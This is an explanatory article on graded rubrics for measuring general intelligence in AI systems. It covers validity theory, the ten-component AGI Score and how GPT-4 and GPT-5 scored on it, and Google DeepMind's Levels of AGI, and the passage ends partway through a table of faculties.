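# Graded rubrics for measuring general intelligence in AI systems, and whether their scores are valid

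## What is a graded rubric for general intelligence, and what does its score claim?

A graded rubric for general intelligence is a scoring guide for rating how broadly capable an artificial intelligence (AI) system is. Its designers divide general intelligence into components, such as knowledge, reasoning and memory, and describe the performance needed to earn each level or point in them. Evaluators then report a cognitive profile (the component scores side by side), a single total, or both. Companies, academics and an intergovernmental organisation have published such rubrics since 2023, partly to give a measurable meaning to "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), a loose term for AI that can match people in most kinds of intellectual work.

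AI researchers have more often tested their systems one task at a time, usually with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with a marking method. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, called this task-oriented evaluation and held that it suits specialised systems, so an evaluator can judge a navigation program by how well it navigates. A general system also has to handle problems it has never faced, so an evaluator needs to know its abilities as well as its results on specific tasks. Graded rubrics are an attempt at this ability-oriented evaluation, although much of their evidence still comes from ordinary benchmarks.

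### Four decisions and a toy rubric

Anyone who builds a rubric makes four decisions. They choose the components, which they may take from a psychological theory or from their own sense of what intelligence includes. They write the anchors, which are the descriptions, human percentiles, pass marks or example tasks that fix what each point on a scale means. They choose the evidence, either results from tests with a marking key or human raters' judgments of which anchor fits the system best. Finally, they decide whether to combine the component scores into a total and, if so, how to weight them.

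A toy rubric with three components, five levels and made-up numbers shows how much each design choice affects the score. The knowledge test has 100 general questions, which 1,000 adults have also answered. The reasoning test has puzzles with one to four hidden rules, and a system passes a group of puzzles if it solves at least 80% of them. In the memory test, an evaluator tells the system 20 facts and asks it to recall them the next day.

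| Level | Knowledge | Reasoning | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outscores fewer than 25% of the adults | Fails the one-rule puzzles | Recalls fewer than 5 facts |
| 2 | Outscores at least 25% | Passes at one rule | Recalls at least 5 |
| 3 | Outscores at least 50% | Passes at two rules | Recalls at least 10 |
| 4 | Outscores at least 90% | Passes at three rules | Recalls at least 15 |
| 5 | Outscores at least 99% | Passes at four rules | Recalls all 20 |

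A hypothetical system outscores 93% of the adults, solves 95% of the one-rule puzzles, 84% of the two-rule puzzles and 40% of the three-rule puzzles, and recalls two facts the next day. Its profile is Knowledge 4, Reasoning 3, Memory 1. Adding the levels gives 8 out of 15, or 53%. If the designers had counted level 1 as zero, because a system can reach it by doing nothing, the same performance would score 5 out of 12, or 42%. If the weakest component had set the overall grade, the system would be at level 1.

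A second system with the profile 3, 3, 2 would also total 8, though it knows less and remembers more. Adding the scores makes the rubric compensatory, meaning that strength in one component makes up for weakness in another. Adding also requires common units. Hernández-Orallo points out that an average assumes the measures are on comparable scales, since a score that runs from 0 to 10,000 will dominate one that runs from 0 to 1. The toy rubric avoids this problem because every scale runs from 1 to 5, but nothing in the table shows that the step from 3 to 4 in Knowledge is as large as the step from 3 to 4 in Memory.

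### What fixes a point on the scale

The Knowledge column is norm-referenced, which means that a system's level depends on how its results compare with those of a stated group of people. Such a level is easy to understand, but its meaning depends on who was in the group. A system that outscores 93% of all adults might outscore only half of those with a university degree. Finley (1975), in *The Effects of Scale Continuity and Behavioral Anchor Specificity*, a dissertation on how supervisors rate employees, also noted that ranking puts people in order without showing how much they differ. Reaching level 5 in Knowledge might therefore take anywhere from three to thirty more correct answers than reaching level 4.

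The anchors for memory are criterion-referenced, which means the system either meets a fixed standard or doesn't, as in a driving test, regardless of how well people perform. The difficulty here is justifying the standard. Someone has to explain why retaining 15 facts earns level 4 and retaining 14 does not, and the level means little unless we know how hard the facts were to retain.

For Reasoning, the designers graded the puzzles before anyone attempted them. They used the number of rules in a puzzle as its demand level, which rates how much of an ability a task requires, regardless of who attempts it. The system's own level is the highest demand level at which it usually succeeds. An evaluator can use these levels to forecast results on new tasks. For example, if a new puzzle has three rules, the evaluator can expect the imagined system to fail it more often than not. The forecast is only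 as accurate as the demand ratings, and a feature that makes a puzzle hard for people may not be what makes it hard for a machine.

Personnel psychologists have long used rating scales with written anchors. A supervisor who gives an employee 5 out of 7 for diligence may mean something different from a colleague who gives the same mark, and one good impression can influence the marks for every other trait, an error called the halo effect. In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed what became known as behaviourally anchored rating scales. In Finley's description of the method, people who know the job, rather than the researcher, name the dimensions of good performance and supply specific examples of behaviour for each. In a step called retranslation, raters then sort the examples back into the dimensions, and the designers keep only the scales whose examples the raters clearly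 distinguished from the rest. A finished instrument usually has five to ten dimensions, according to Pulakos (1984) in *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats*. Each dimension has a general description and a list of behaviours ordered from excellent to poor, and the rater picks the level that fits.

The evidence for these scales is mixed. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) associates them with better prediction, higher reliability and less bias in structured job interviews. Pulakos, however, cited a series of comparisons in which changing the format had done little to improve ratings, and studied rater training instead. In her experiment, 144 students rated videotaped managers. Among those who used the anchored scales, students who had first practised applying common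 standards came closest to the experts' ratings, followed by students trained to count behaviours and then by untrained students. Anchors appear to work best when raters already share an understanding of them.

Anchors may also work poorly outside the setting they were written for. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed in One Setting and Used in Another* (1974) compared ratings of nurses made with borrowed anchors and with a plain numerical scale. Raters agreed slightly more when they used the borrowed anchors, but the plain scale led to less leniency and separated good nurses from poor ones more clearly. One suggested reason was that some anchors did not suit the new setting. A designer who applies anchors written for people to an AI system takes a similar risk, with a much larger change of setting.

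### From a correct mark to "general intelligence"

Someone who publishes the profile 4, 3, 1, or the total of 53%, may be making any of four claims. The claims differ greatly in strength, and each depends on the weaker ones.

The most modest claim is that the marking was right, meaning that the key held correct answers, the graders applied the anchors as written, and the system did score 84% on the two-rule puzzles. Even this claim can be wrong. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, lists wrong answers in the key among the faults that distort benchmark scores.

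A reader who treats 84% as a forecast also assumes that the system would do about as well on other two-rule puzzles. That is reasonable if the test puzzles were a fair sample and the system had not seen them before. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, learn from vast amounts of internet text that may include the test, and Kearns notes that a model can then score well by memorising. The thesis also cites studies in which small changes, such as a paraphrase or different names in an arithmetic problem, drastically changed performance, and a score that sensitive to wording is poor evidence of how the system would do on other problems.

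Calling the result "Reasoning 3" adds a claim about what the puzzles measure. Suppose the system does equally well on fresh two-rule puzzles, but only because it has learned that the correct option tends to share the most features with the wrong ones. The result would hold across tasks of this kind, but it would be a mistake to call it "reasoning". Kearns observes that AI researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were capabilities, whereas users care little about any one mathematics benchmark. They want to know whether the system can do mathematics, because that decides whether it can file their taxes or teach their children.

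The strongest claim is that the components together make up general intelligence, so that 53% measures how much of it the system has. For this claim to hold, each component's score has to measure the ability it is named after, the components have to cover what general intelligence consists of, and the rule for combining them has to be justified. The toy rubric omits perception, planning and dealing with other people, so a system could score 15 out of 15 and be incapable of all three. The table also gives no reason for assigning memory a third of the weight. More careful marking cannot fix either problem, because both concern what general intelligence is.

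### Construct validity and reliability

In psychology, a construct is an attribute, such as reasoning ability, that nobody observes directly and that a tester infers from performance. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) defines it as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". The paper distinguishes construct validation from simpler cases. An employer may not care whether applicants can manipulate blocks, as long as scores on a block test predict success in the job. Job success is then the criterion, and the employer only has to show that scores correlate with it. When a test samples the skill of interest, as a typing test does for typists, the tester has to show that the sample is fair. Construct validation is needed when neither a criterion nor a body of content adequately defines the quality being tested, as with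 general intelligence in machines.

Their example is a test, X, that correlates 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. Using X only to predict sweating doesn't require an interpretation of what it measures. If a psychologist says that X measures proneness to anxiety, however, there are rival interpretations, such as that it measures academic ambition. Further results can then support or weaken each interpretation. X correlates 0.68 with an established anxiety scale and 0.45 with other students' ratings of tenseness, but its correlations with social class and vocational aims are negligible. This pattern fits anxiety and makes ambition unlikely. No single number establishes the interpretation, which depends on a theory of what anxiety should and should not correlate with. Gregory Smith's *On construct validity*, a review written fifty years later,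 also describes validating such measures as basic theory testing.

Samuel Messick, a psychometrician whose account of validity became standard in the late 1980s, widened the idea. He treated validity as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from scores and the actions they take based on them. On this view, validity is a property of an interpretation of a score rather than of the test itself, so the same test may support one interpretation and not another. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support interpreting a score as a measure of the intended construct. Messick also identified two ways a test can fall short. It can cover too little of the construct, as the toy memory test does by checking only isolated facts after a single day, or it can measure something else, as the puzzles would if their wording were so dense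 that poor readers failed them.

Reliability is narrower than validity. Scores are reliable to the extent that they are free of random error, so that a second run or a second rater gives much the same result. Reliability is easy to mistake for validity, but two raters can agree perfectly because both attend to the same irrelevant feature. Finley recounts a 1959 study of submarine sailors in which aptitude tests and training results predicted ratings better when the raters disagreed than when they agreed. One explanation is that raters who disagreed had seen different parts of the sailors' work and so together covered more of it. If the imagined AI system scores 84% on the puzzles every time, the evaluator has good evidence that the score is consistent but none about what the puzzles measure.

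A rubric can start as an imperfect measure. Cronbach and Meehl recall that psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' judgements. As evidence accumulated, psychologists came to trust the scale over the teachers, and they took a high score as a reason to doubt a teacher who thought the child stupid. Cronbach and Meehl compare this to the thermometer, which began as a stand-in for the feeling of heat and became a better guide than the feeling. A rough rubric could improve in the same way if its scores contribute to enough successful predictions.

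### Factor analysis, g and CHC theory

In human ability testing, the evidence about which components exist and whether they form a whole comes from correlations between test scores. Suppose that many adults take four tests and their scores correlate as follows (the figures are again fictitious). A correlation of 1 means that the scores on two tests rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means that they have no linear relation.

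| | Vocabulary | Pattern puzzles | Arithmetic | Digit recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Arithmetic | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Digit recall | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

People who do well on one test tend to do well on the others, even when the tests look unrelated. Psychologists regularly find that every correlation between the tests is positive, and they call this pattern the positive manifold.

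Factor analysis is a statistical method that explains such a table by a few unobserved variables, called factors. One factor is enough for this table. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor: 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for pattern puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for digit recall. If the factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two of them should equal the product of their loadings. That product is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 for vocabulary and pattern puzzles, and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for arithmetic and digit recall. These and the other four products match the table. The square of a test's loading is the share of its variation that the factor accounts for, from 64% for vocabulary to 25% for digit recall. When the tests span many different abilities, psychologists call the common factor g, for general.

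Real tables rarely fit a single factor so neatly. If a reading test with a loading of 0.7 is added, g alone would produce a correlation of 0.56 between reading and vocabulary. If the observed correlation is 0.75, and other verbal tests also correlate more strongly than g would produce, the analyst adds a factor for verbal ability. Factor analysis can therefore suggest components as well as a total. *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents* (Sprecher, 1965) used it to split a broad rating of engineers into separate components for scales of Smith and Kendall's type. Factors still need interpretation. Cronbach and Meehl warned that when two tests fail to correlate as expected, the figures alone cannot show whether the fault lies in one of the tests or in the idea of the construct. Factors summarise how the members of a population differ, so an analyst cannot extract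 them from the scores of a single person or machine.

The Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after the psychologists Raymond Cattell, John Horn and John Carroll, arranges the results of decades of such analyses in three layers. The bottom layer contains dozens of narrow abilities, such as induction, which is finding the rule behind a set of examples. Narrow abilities whose tests correlate strongly with one another form a broad ability in the middle layer. Induction, for example, falls under fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, and vocabulary falls under acquired knowledge. Other broad abilities include working memory, visual processing and processing speed. The top layer is g, which psychologists disagree about more than the other layers. The theory describes differences among people, so a designer who uses its broad abilities as the components of an AI rubric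 assumes that they are also the right divisions for machines. The designer also assumes that the tests have measurement invariance, meaning that a machine and a person of equal ability have the same expected score.

The main published rubrics differ in what they measure and how they grade it. Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, from November 2023, grade AI systems by the percentage of skilled adults whose performance they match. The ADeLe scales, from March 2025, rate how much of each ability a task demands and derive a system's ability profile from its successes and failures. The AI Capability Indicators of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), from June 2025, describe five levels for each of several human abilities, and experts judge which level current AI has reached. The AGI Score, which Dan Hendrycks and co-authors proposed in October 2025, adds up scores on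 ten components, taken largely from CHC theory, to give a total between 0 and 100%. Google DeepMind's cognitive taxonomy, from 2026, lists the faculties on which its researchers propose to compare AI systems with people.

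## How does the ten-component AGI Score turn test results into a percentage?

An AI system earns points by passing tests, and the points add up to a percentage called its AGI Score. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues proposed the score in *A Definition of AGI* in October 2025 and revised the paper that December. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco. His 32 co-authors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who often criticises AI companies' claims, and the psychologist Kevin McGrew, who helped develop CHC theory.

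"A Definition of AGI" counts an AI as AGI if it at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth of its abilities and how good it is at each. The comparison is with one educated person, not with the combined expertise of all educated people. The definition leaves out movement and touch because the aim is to measure the mind alone. It also leaves out economic value, since a product such as the iPhone can earn billions without being intelligent, and the score is not meant to forecast how much work AI will automate.

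Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately because a strength in one can mask a weakness in another. A chatbot that forgets everything between conversations can still seem to remember a project if its user pastes in the earlier documents each time. They call such workarounds "capability contortions". They turned to psychologists' tests because many are designed to isolate particular abilities.

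### Where the 100 points go

The ten components are worth 10 percentage points each. The authors divide each component into sub-scores, mostly worth between 1 and 4 points.

| Component | Sub-scores, with the most points each can earn |
|---|---|
| General knowledge | Commonsense 2, science 2, social science 2, history 2, culture 2 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words 1, reading comprehension 3, writing 3, English usage 3 |
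| Mathematics | Arithmetic 2, algebra 2, geometry 2, probability 2, calculus 2 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction 2, induction 4, theory of mind (working out what others believe or want) 2, planning 1, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory | Text 2, sound 2, images and video 4, combinations of these 2 |
| Long-term memory storage | Associations 4, gist of stories and events 3, exact recall 3 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency 6, avoiding made-up answers 4 |
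| Visual processing | Perception 4, generating images and video 3, visual reasoning 2, scanning a complex scene 1 |
| Auditory processing | Speech sounds 1, speech recognition 4, voice 3, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| Speed | Ten tests, such as reading, arithmetic and reaction time, 1 each |

The ten components have equal weights because it isn't known how much each should count. In people, tests of on-the-spot reasoning predict results on other mental tests well, which might justify giving reasoning more than a tenth of the total. But Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the same correlation may not hold for AI systems.

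The authors explain the weights within components less fully. Images and video get 4 of the 10 points for working memory because other components already test memory for text and sound to some extent. But a responsive, natural-sounding voice earns 3 points, as many as theory of mind and planning together. Moving a mouse pointer as fast as a person earns as many points as planning. They describe their weights as one of many possible configurations.

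### How a system earns a point

Many of the rules are pass marks on existing benchmarks. To earn the 2 points for commonsense, a system must score above 85% on PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical situations, and above 80% on a test of commonsense morality, without access to a search engine. There is no partial credit, so a system that scores 84% on PIQA gets none of the 2 points. To earn the 4 points for avoiding made-up answers, or "hallucinations", a system must hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of very specific factual questions.

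Some of these marks come from human results. The paper gives 86% as the human level on LogiQA 2.0, a test of logical deduction, and a system that matches it can earn the 2 points for deduction. In speech recognition, a system earns 2 points if its word error rate is below the human rate of 5.83% on clear recordings, and another 2 if it is below the human rate of 12.69% on harder ones.

Exam grades decide most of the knowledge points. American secondary-school students can take Advanced Placement (AP) exams in university-level subjects, graded from 1 to 5. The authors say a 5 often places a student at about the 80th percentile or higher among those who sit the exam. A 5 in chemistry or biology earns one point, while the physics point requires a 5 on two exams. Science is capped at 2 points, so a system needs only two of the three subjects for full marks. It also needs only two of five social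 sciences and two of four kinds of history. A system could therefore earn all 6 points in these areas while failing biology, psychology and European history. The authors justify the cap by saying they want to test for appreciable knowledge, not knowledge of every subject.

In each of the ten speed tests, a system earns its point by matching the speed of the average well-educated adult, and any time it spends "thinking" before it answers counts against it. A system that writes a hundred times faster than the average adult gets the same point as one that only matches the average. The fluency tests use a similar standard. One asks for as many uses of a pencil as possible in a minute, and the grader compares the number and originality of the answers with those of a typical well-educated adult. The paper does not include average speeds for people, so a grader has to find or collect them.

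A few points come from psychologists' tests. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, the test-taker sorts cards by an unstated rule, is told only whether each choice was right, and has to notice when the rule changes. A system that makes fewer than 15 errors can earn the point for adaptation.

Other tasks come with a description and examples, and the grader decides how to mark them. The image generation examples include a horse with eight legs and an amplifier knob numbered from 1 to 11. For scanning, a system has to find its way through a maze and spot Waldo in a crowd. Probability and calculus have sample problems but no pass mark.

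Numerical marks or exam grades fully or partly determine a little under half of the 100 points. Another 15 points depend mainly on comparisons with a typical or average educated adult. For the remaining third or so, the grader decides what counts as a pass.

### The induction rule in full

Induction has the most detailed scoring rule. Hendrycks and colleagues test this ability with Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles in which the test-taker has to infer the pattern in a grid of shapes to find the missing one. They have two private sets of these puzzles, which makes it harder for a company to train its system on the answers. Each set comes in two versions, one with pictures and one that describes the same shapes in words.

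For each form, the grader finds the system's percentile on both sets, compared with a human population, and averages the two. The average percentile, *p*, then determines the points:

| Average percentile | Points for the verbal form | Points for the picture form |
|---|---|---|
| *p* below 50 | 0 | 0 |
| *p* from 50 to just under 90 | 1 | 1 |
| *p* of 90 or more | 2 | 2 |

For example, a system might reach the 96th and 88th percentiles on the verbal sets, and the 44th and 52nd on the picture sets. Its verbal average is 92, which earns 2 points. Its picture average is 48, which earns none, so it gets 2 of the 4 points for induction. If it had reached the 56th percentile instead of the 52nd on the second picture set, the picture average would have been 50 and the total 3. Further improvement on the picture sets would then earn nothing more until that average reached 90.

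GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, earned 2 of the 4 points. Hendrycks and his co-authors, who include Adam Khoja, do not publish how these points were split between the verbal and visual forms. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) reported that AI models did worse than most people on Raven's puzzles in picture form. When the puzzles were described in words, the best models scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. GPT-5 probably followed this pattern. If so, both of its points came from the verbal form, which would put it at or above the 90th percentile there.

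The gap between the two forms also casts doubt on what the picture form measures. Both pose the same logical problem, so a system that solves only the verbal one may have trouble with seeing the shapes, not with inferring the rule. Khoja and Hiscott draw this conclusion. They cite an engineer who enlarged puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract grid puzzles, without changing their logic, and found that models performed much worse. In Messick's terms, the picture form seems to measure something besides the intended construct.

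Hendrycks and colleagues count both the verbal and visual forms of the puzzles because they do not want to favour words over images, and an educated adult can solve the puzzles in either form. That is a fair reason to include pictures somewhere in the rubric. But if GPT-5 lost two points under reasoning because of poor vision, its 7 out of 10 in that component understates its reasoning and includes a hidden second penalty for weak vision.

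### Remembering after 48 hours

Long-term memory storage is the ability to take in new information and keep it. The grader must present the information in one session and test for it in a new one, usually after "48 hours' worth of experiences" and sometimes after a week's worth. The system is not allowed to use external tools.

In one test, the system reads a new 3,000-word short story and later answers questions about its plot and characters. In another, it learns an invented cipher by name and has to use it two days later. It may also have to reproduce a limerick exactly, match names to voices, or recall a list of 10 to 20 words. For the word list, it must remember at least 90% of the words, and at least 90% of its answers must be correct. In one test of habit, it must still sign off a user's emails in the right way after a week, without a reminder.

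The new session is essential because a language model's context window, the material it can take into account at one time, can hold a great deal of text. If the story were still there, the system could look it up, and the test would measure working memory. The delay is less clear, because the authors do not say how much text, sound or video amounts to two days' worth of experience for a machine.

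Graders must also interpret the ban on tools, which is itself a contested choice. The paper gives internet search as its example of a tool but does not say whether the ban covers a chatbot's built-in memory feature, which saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations. A grader who allowed the feature might award a point or more for remembering preferences, while a stricter grader would award none.

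### Necessary marks, sufficient marks and the grader's judgement

Many pass marks are only minimum requirements. For theory of mind, scores of at least 87.5% on one benchmark and 85.4% on another are both "necessary" for the 2 points. If a system reaches them, the grader still has to judge whether it can work out what other people believe in situations that the benchmarks do not cover.

A score above 95% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, is "sufficient" for 2 points in arithmetic, subject to checks for memorisation and robustness. A system that scores 93% might still deserve the points on other evidence. The checks also require judgement. Hendrycks and colleagues advise graders to rephrase questions or try similar ones, in case a company has trained its system on the test, but set no limit on how far the score may fall before the system loses its points.

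The rule for visual perception covers five tasks: recognising images, captioning them, spotting what is odd in them, captioning video clips and spotting what is odd in video. A system earns 2 points if it can do one of these tasks and 4 only if it can do all five, so a system that can do four apparently scores the same as a system that can do one. In image and video generation, by contrast, each of three tasks adds a point. The authors do not explain the difference.

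They do defend the general reliance on judgement. They describe their definition as a collection of tasks that anyone can assess by hand with the best tests available at the time, rather than a dataset or an automatic evaluation. Any fixed set of questions covers only part of an ability and loses its value once systems have trained on it. A description of the task lasts longer because a grader can always write new questions.

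Two careful graders may arrive at different totals without either making a mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this, writing that people can publish their own estimates and readers can decide whether a grader's judgement seems reasonable. But this means a figure such as 57% looks more precise than it is. Disagreement about two or three of the larger sub-scores could move the total by ten points, and the paper includes neither a second grader's marks nor a margin of error.

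### What GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored

Hendrycks and colleagues graded two OpenAI models, GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025). They ran GPT-5 in a mode that automatically adjusts how long it reasons. They first announced a total of 58% for GPT-5 and later changed it to 57%.

| Component (out of 10) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture (1 of 2) |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None lost |
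| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None lost |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction (2 of 4), adaptation (0 of 1) |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Sound (0 of 2), images and video (1 of 4), combinations (1 of 2) |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Fluency (4 of 6), made-up answers (0 of 4) |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception (2 of 4), generation (2 of 3), reasoning (0 of 2), scanning (0 of 1) |
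| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds (0 of 1), voice (2 of 3), rhythm (0 of 1), musical judgement (0 of 1) |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of the ten tests |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** | |

GPT-5 scored zero out of 4 points for avoiding made-up answers. Khoja and Hiscott report that it hallucinated on more than 30% of SimpleQA questions, and the limit is 5%. A later model that hallucinated on 6% would also score zero, although its users would notice a large improvement. Lowering the rate from 6% to 4% would then earn all 4 points.

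GPT-5 also scored zero for visual reasoning. The rule requires more than 80% on each of five benchmarks, including SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. GPT-5 scored 70.8% on part of SPACE, against a human average of 88.9%, and that alone would rule out both points. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from May 2024, had scored 43.8% on the same questions, so the improvement of 27 percentage points added nothing to the AGI Score.

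GPT-5's 2 points for perception also make sense under the rule. To earn 4, a system has to score above 85% on IntPhys 2, in which it watches videos and judges whether the events are physically possible. According to Khoja and Hiscott, the best models of the time did only slightly better than chance, so none could have earned 4. GPT-5 could still earn 2 points for one of the other perception tasks.

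A zero, such as GPT-4's for reasoning, means that the system met none of the pass marks, though it may still have some of the ability. The thresholds also make the total a poor basis for extrapolation. A model can improve for a year without gaining a point and then gain several from a small further improvement, so the rise from 27% to 57% does not establish a rate of progress.

The 30-point rise also includes new kinds of input and better problem-solving. Both matter to users, but the total does not distinguish them. Ten of the points came from visual and auditory processing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, as tested, it handled neither images nor sound. Another 6 came from mathematics and 7 from reasoning, where GPT-5 solved problems that GPT-4 could not.

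The components also overlap more than the table suggests. One of the six fluency tests requires a system to name objects in a slideshow, and another requires it to draw designs. Since GPT-4 could do neither, its 4 points for fluency must have come from the four tests that need only words. Some tests of knowledge, reasoning, working memory, memory storage and speed also use images, so poor vision can lower a system's score in seven of the ten components. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that many of their tests draw on several abilities, as most complex thinking does. A low score in one component is therefore harder to interpret, because the cause may be a weakness in another.

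### What the authors concede about the total

Hendrycks and colleagues publish a total for convenience but warn that it could mislead. A system with full marks in nine components and none in memory storage would score 90%, yet it would have a kind of amnesia that severely limited what it could do. They recommend that evaluators report the cognitive profile as well as the total. They also compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, which fits poorly with a total that lets strong components make up for weak ones.

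Their other stated limitations are that the tests are in English and lean towards American culture, the knowledge questions sample only some subjects, and the rubric omits abilities such as the bodily skill in Howard Gardner's theory of multiple intelligences.

A score of 100% also requires more than the definition implies. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, takes 100% to represent the human level, a natural reading of "a well-educated adult". But full marks require competition-level algebra and geometry, multivariable calculus, a place in the top tenth on Raven's puzzles, good musical judgement and quick reactions. Few graduates could manage all of that. The limitations section of the paper that introduced the score describes 100% as the level of a "highly proficient" person who has mastered every tested area, rather than someone who merely has a degree. The paper reports no total for any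 person, so we can't tell how far GPT-5's 57% fell below the score of an ordinary educated adult.

GPT-5's score of 57% may not show how much of the work towards AGI is done, because the remaining points seem to differ greatly in difficulty. Khoja and Hiscott described the model as "roughly halfway to AGI", but their own analysis suggests this uneven difficulty. They expected ordinary research and engineering to deliver most of the missing vision, hearing, speed and accuracy, but thought long-term memory storage would need a breakthrough comparable to the first reasoning models in 2024. On that view, the 10 points for memory storage could take longer than the other 33. Khoja put the chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% at 50% by the end of 2028 and 80% by the end of 2030. His forecast depends heavily on memory storage, in which both models scored zero, because no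 model can score above 95% without earning more than half of the points for storage.

The published results date from 2025. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website, and web searches found no AGI Score for a 2026 model from them or from an independent grader. Anyone may grade a system, but this requires dozens of separate tests, some spread over days. An outsider would also have to replace the two private sets of Raven's puzzles, so even a careful new score would not be strictly comparable with those for GPT-4 and GPT-5.

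## How do Google DeepMind's frameworks place AI systems among people?

Google DeepMind has published two frameworks that rate an AI system by the share of people it outperforms, whereas most points in the AGI Score depend on passing a test or satisfying a grader. Levels of AGI, from 2023, compares systems with people who have the relevant skill. A taxonomy of ten mental faculties, from March 2026, comes with a plan to compare systems with a broad sample of adults.

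### The grid of performance and generality

In *Position*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) examined nine existing definitions of AGI before proposing their own. One definition counted the chatbots of the time as AGI because they could attempt so many tasks, however unreliably. Another required consciousness, which there is no agreed way to detect in a machine. A third depended on economic value, which a capable system might never produce if the law or public opinion kept it out of use. Morris and colleagues rate what a system can do on non-physical tasks, regardless of how it works or whether anyone has deployed it.

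Google DeepMind's grid classifies AI systems by performance and generality. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given level of performance. The grid has six levels of performance and two of generality. A narrow system does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general system handles a wide range of tasks, including learning new skills.

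| Level | Performance needed | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | None | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do the work |
| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | SHRDLU, a rule-based program from 1971 | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 |
| 2: Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None |
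| 3: Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4: Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue, the Go program AlphaGo | None |
| 5: Superhuman | Outperforms everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None |

These ratings are now mainly of historical interest. In a September 2025 revision, Morris and colleagues renamed level 4, originally "Virtuoso", but kept their 2023 examples.

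"Skilled adults" are those who have the skill in question. To rate a system's written English, for example, an evaluator would compare it only with adults who are literate and fluent in English. Morris and colleagues judged that the leading chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at a few tasks, such as writing short essays and simple programs, but still Emerging at most others, including mathematics and getting facts right. A general system's rating is the level it reaches on most tasks, so the chatbots counted as "Emerging AGI". Morris and colleagues thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most people had meant by AGI.

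"Levels of AGI" estimates these ratings without measuring any percentiles. It rates DALL-E 2 as Expert because the system's pictures were better than most people could draw, although that level requires outperforming 90% of people who have drawing skills. The paper withholds the next level because the system drew hands with the wrong number of fingers and produced illegible text. It adds that the system might be only Competent in everyday use, since most people did not know how to word requests to get its best results.

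Morris and colleagues rate autonomy on a separate scale, which runs from no AI through tools under full human control to fully autonomous agents. Higher capability makes more autonomy possible, but designers still choose how much to allow. An Expert-level system could therefore be limited to giving advice when asked.

### Which tasks, and how many?

The performance levels have percentiles, but the generality dimension has no list of tasks. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master, and whether it must pass certain ones, such as learning a new skill. They do not build a benchmark, which they say would need contributions from many organisations and disciplines. They propose that it cover language, mathematics, spatial reasoning, social intelligence, learning and creativity, favour tasks that people value in real life, and keep adding new tasks.

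The choice of tasks can determine the rating. A system might reach the 50th percentile on every writing and programming task but fail every task that involves learning over several days. If the list contains 80 tasks of the first kind and 20 of the second, the system is Competent on 80% of them. If it contains 50 of each, the same system is Competent on only 50%.

The share of tasks required for each level matters as much. Morris and colleagues define each level by performance on "most" tasks, which could mean 51%. Later they say the share would probably be very high, but less than 100%, because people are also uneven in their abilities and still count as generally intelligent. They give 90% as an example but don't adopt it. The system that is Competent on 80% of tasks would be a Competent AGI under a simple majority rule, but not even an Emerging AGI under a 90% rule, because it fails the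 other 20% outright.

Evaluators can show that a system has not reached a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Showing that it has reached the level is harder, because they have to keep inventing tasks until the remaining failures are too unusual to matter in practice, and they may disagree about when that is.

### Ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes what a test of generality should cover. It divides general intelligence into eight basic faculties and two composite ones, which combine several of the others. Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg worked on both this paper and *Levels of AGI*.

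| Faculty | Examples of what it includes |
|---|---|
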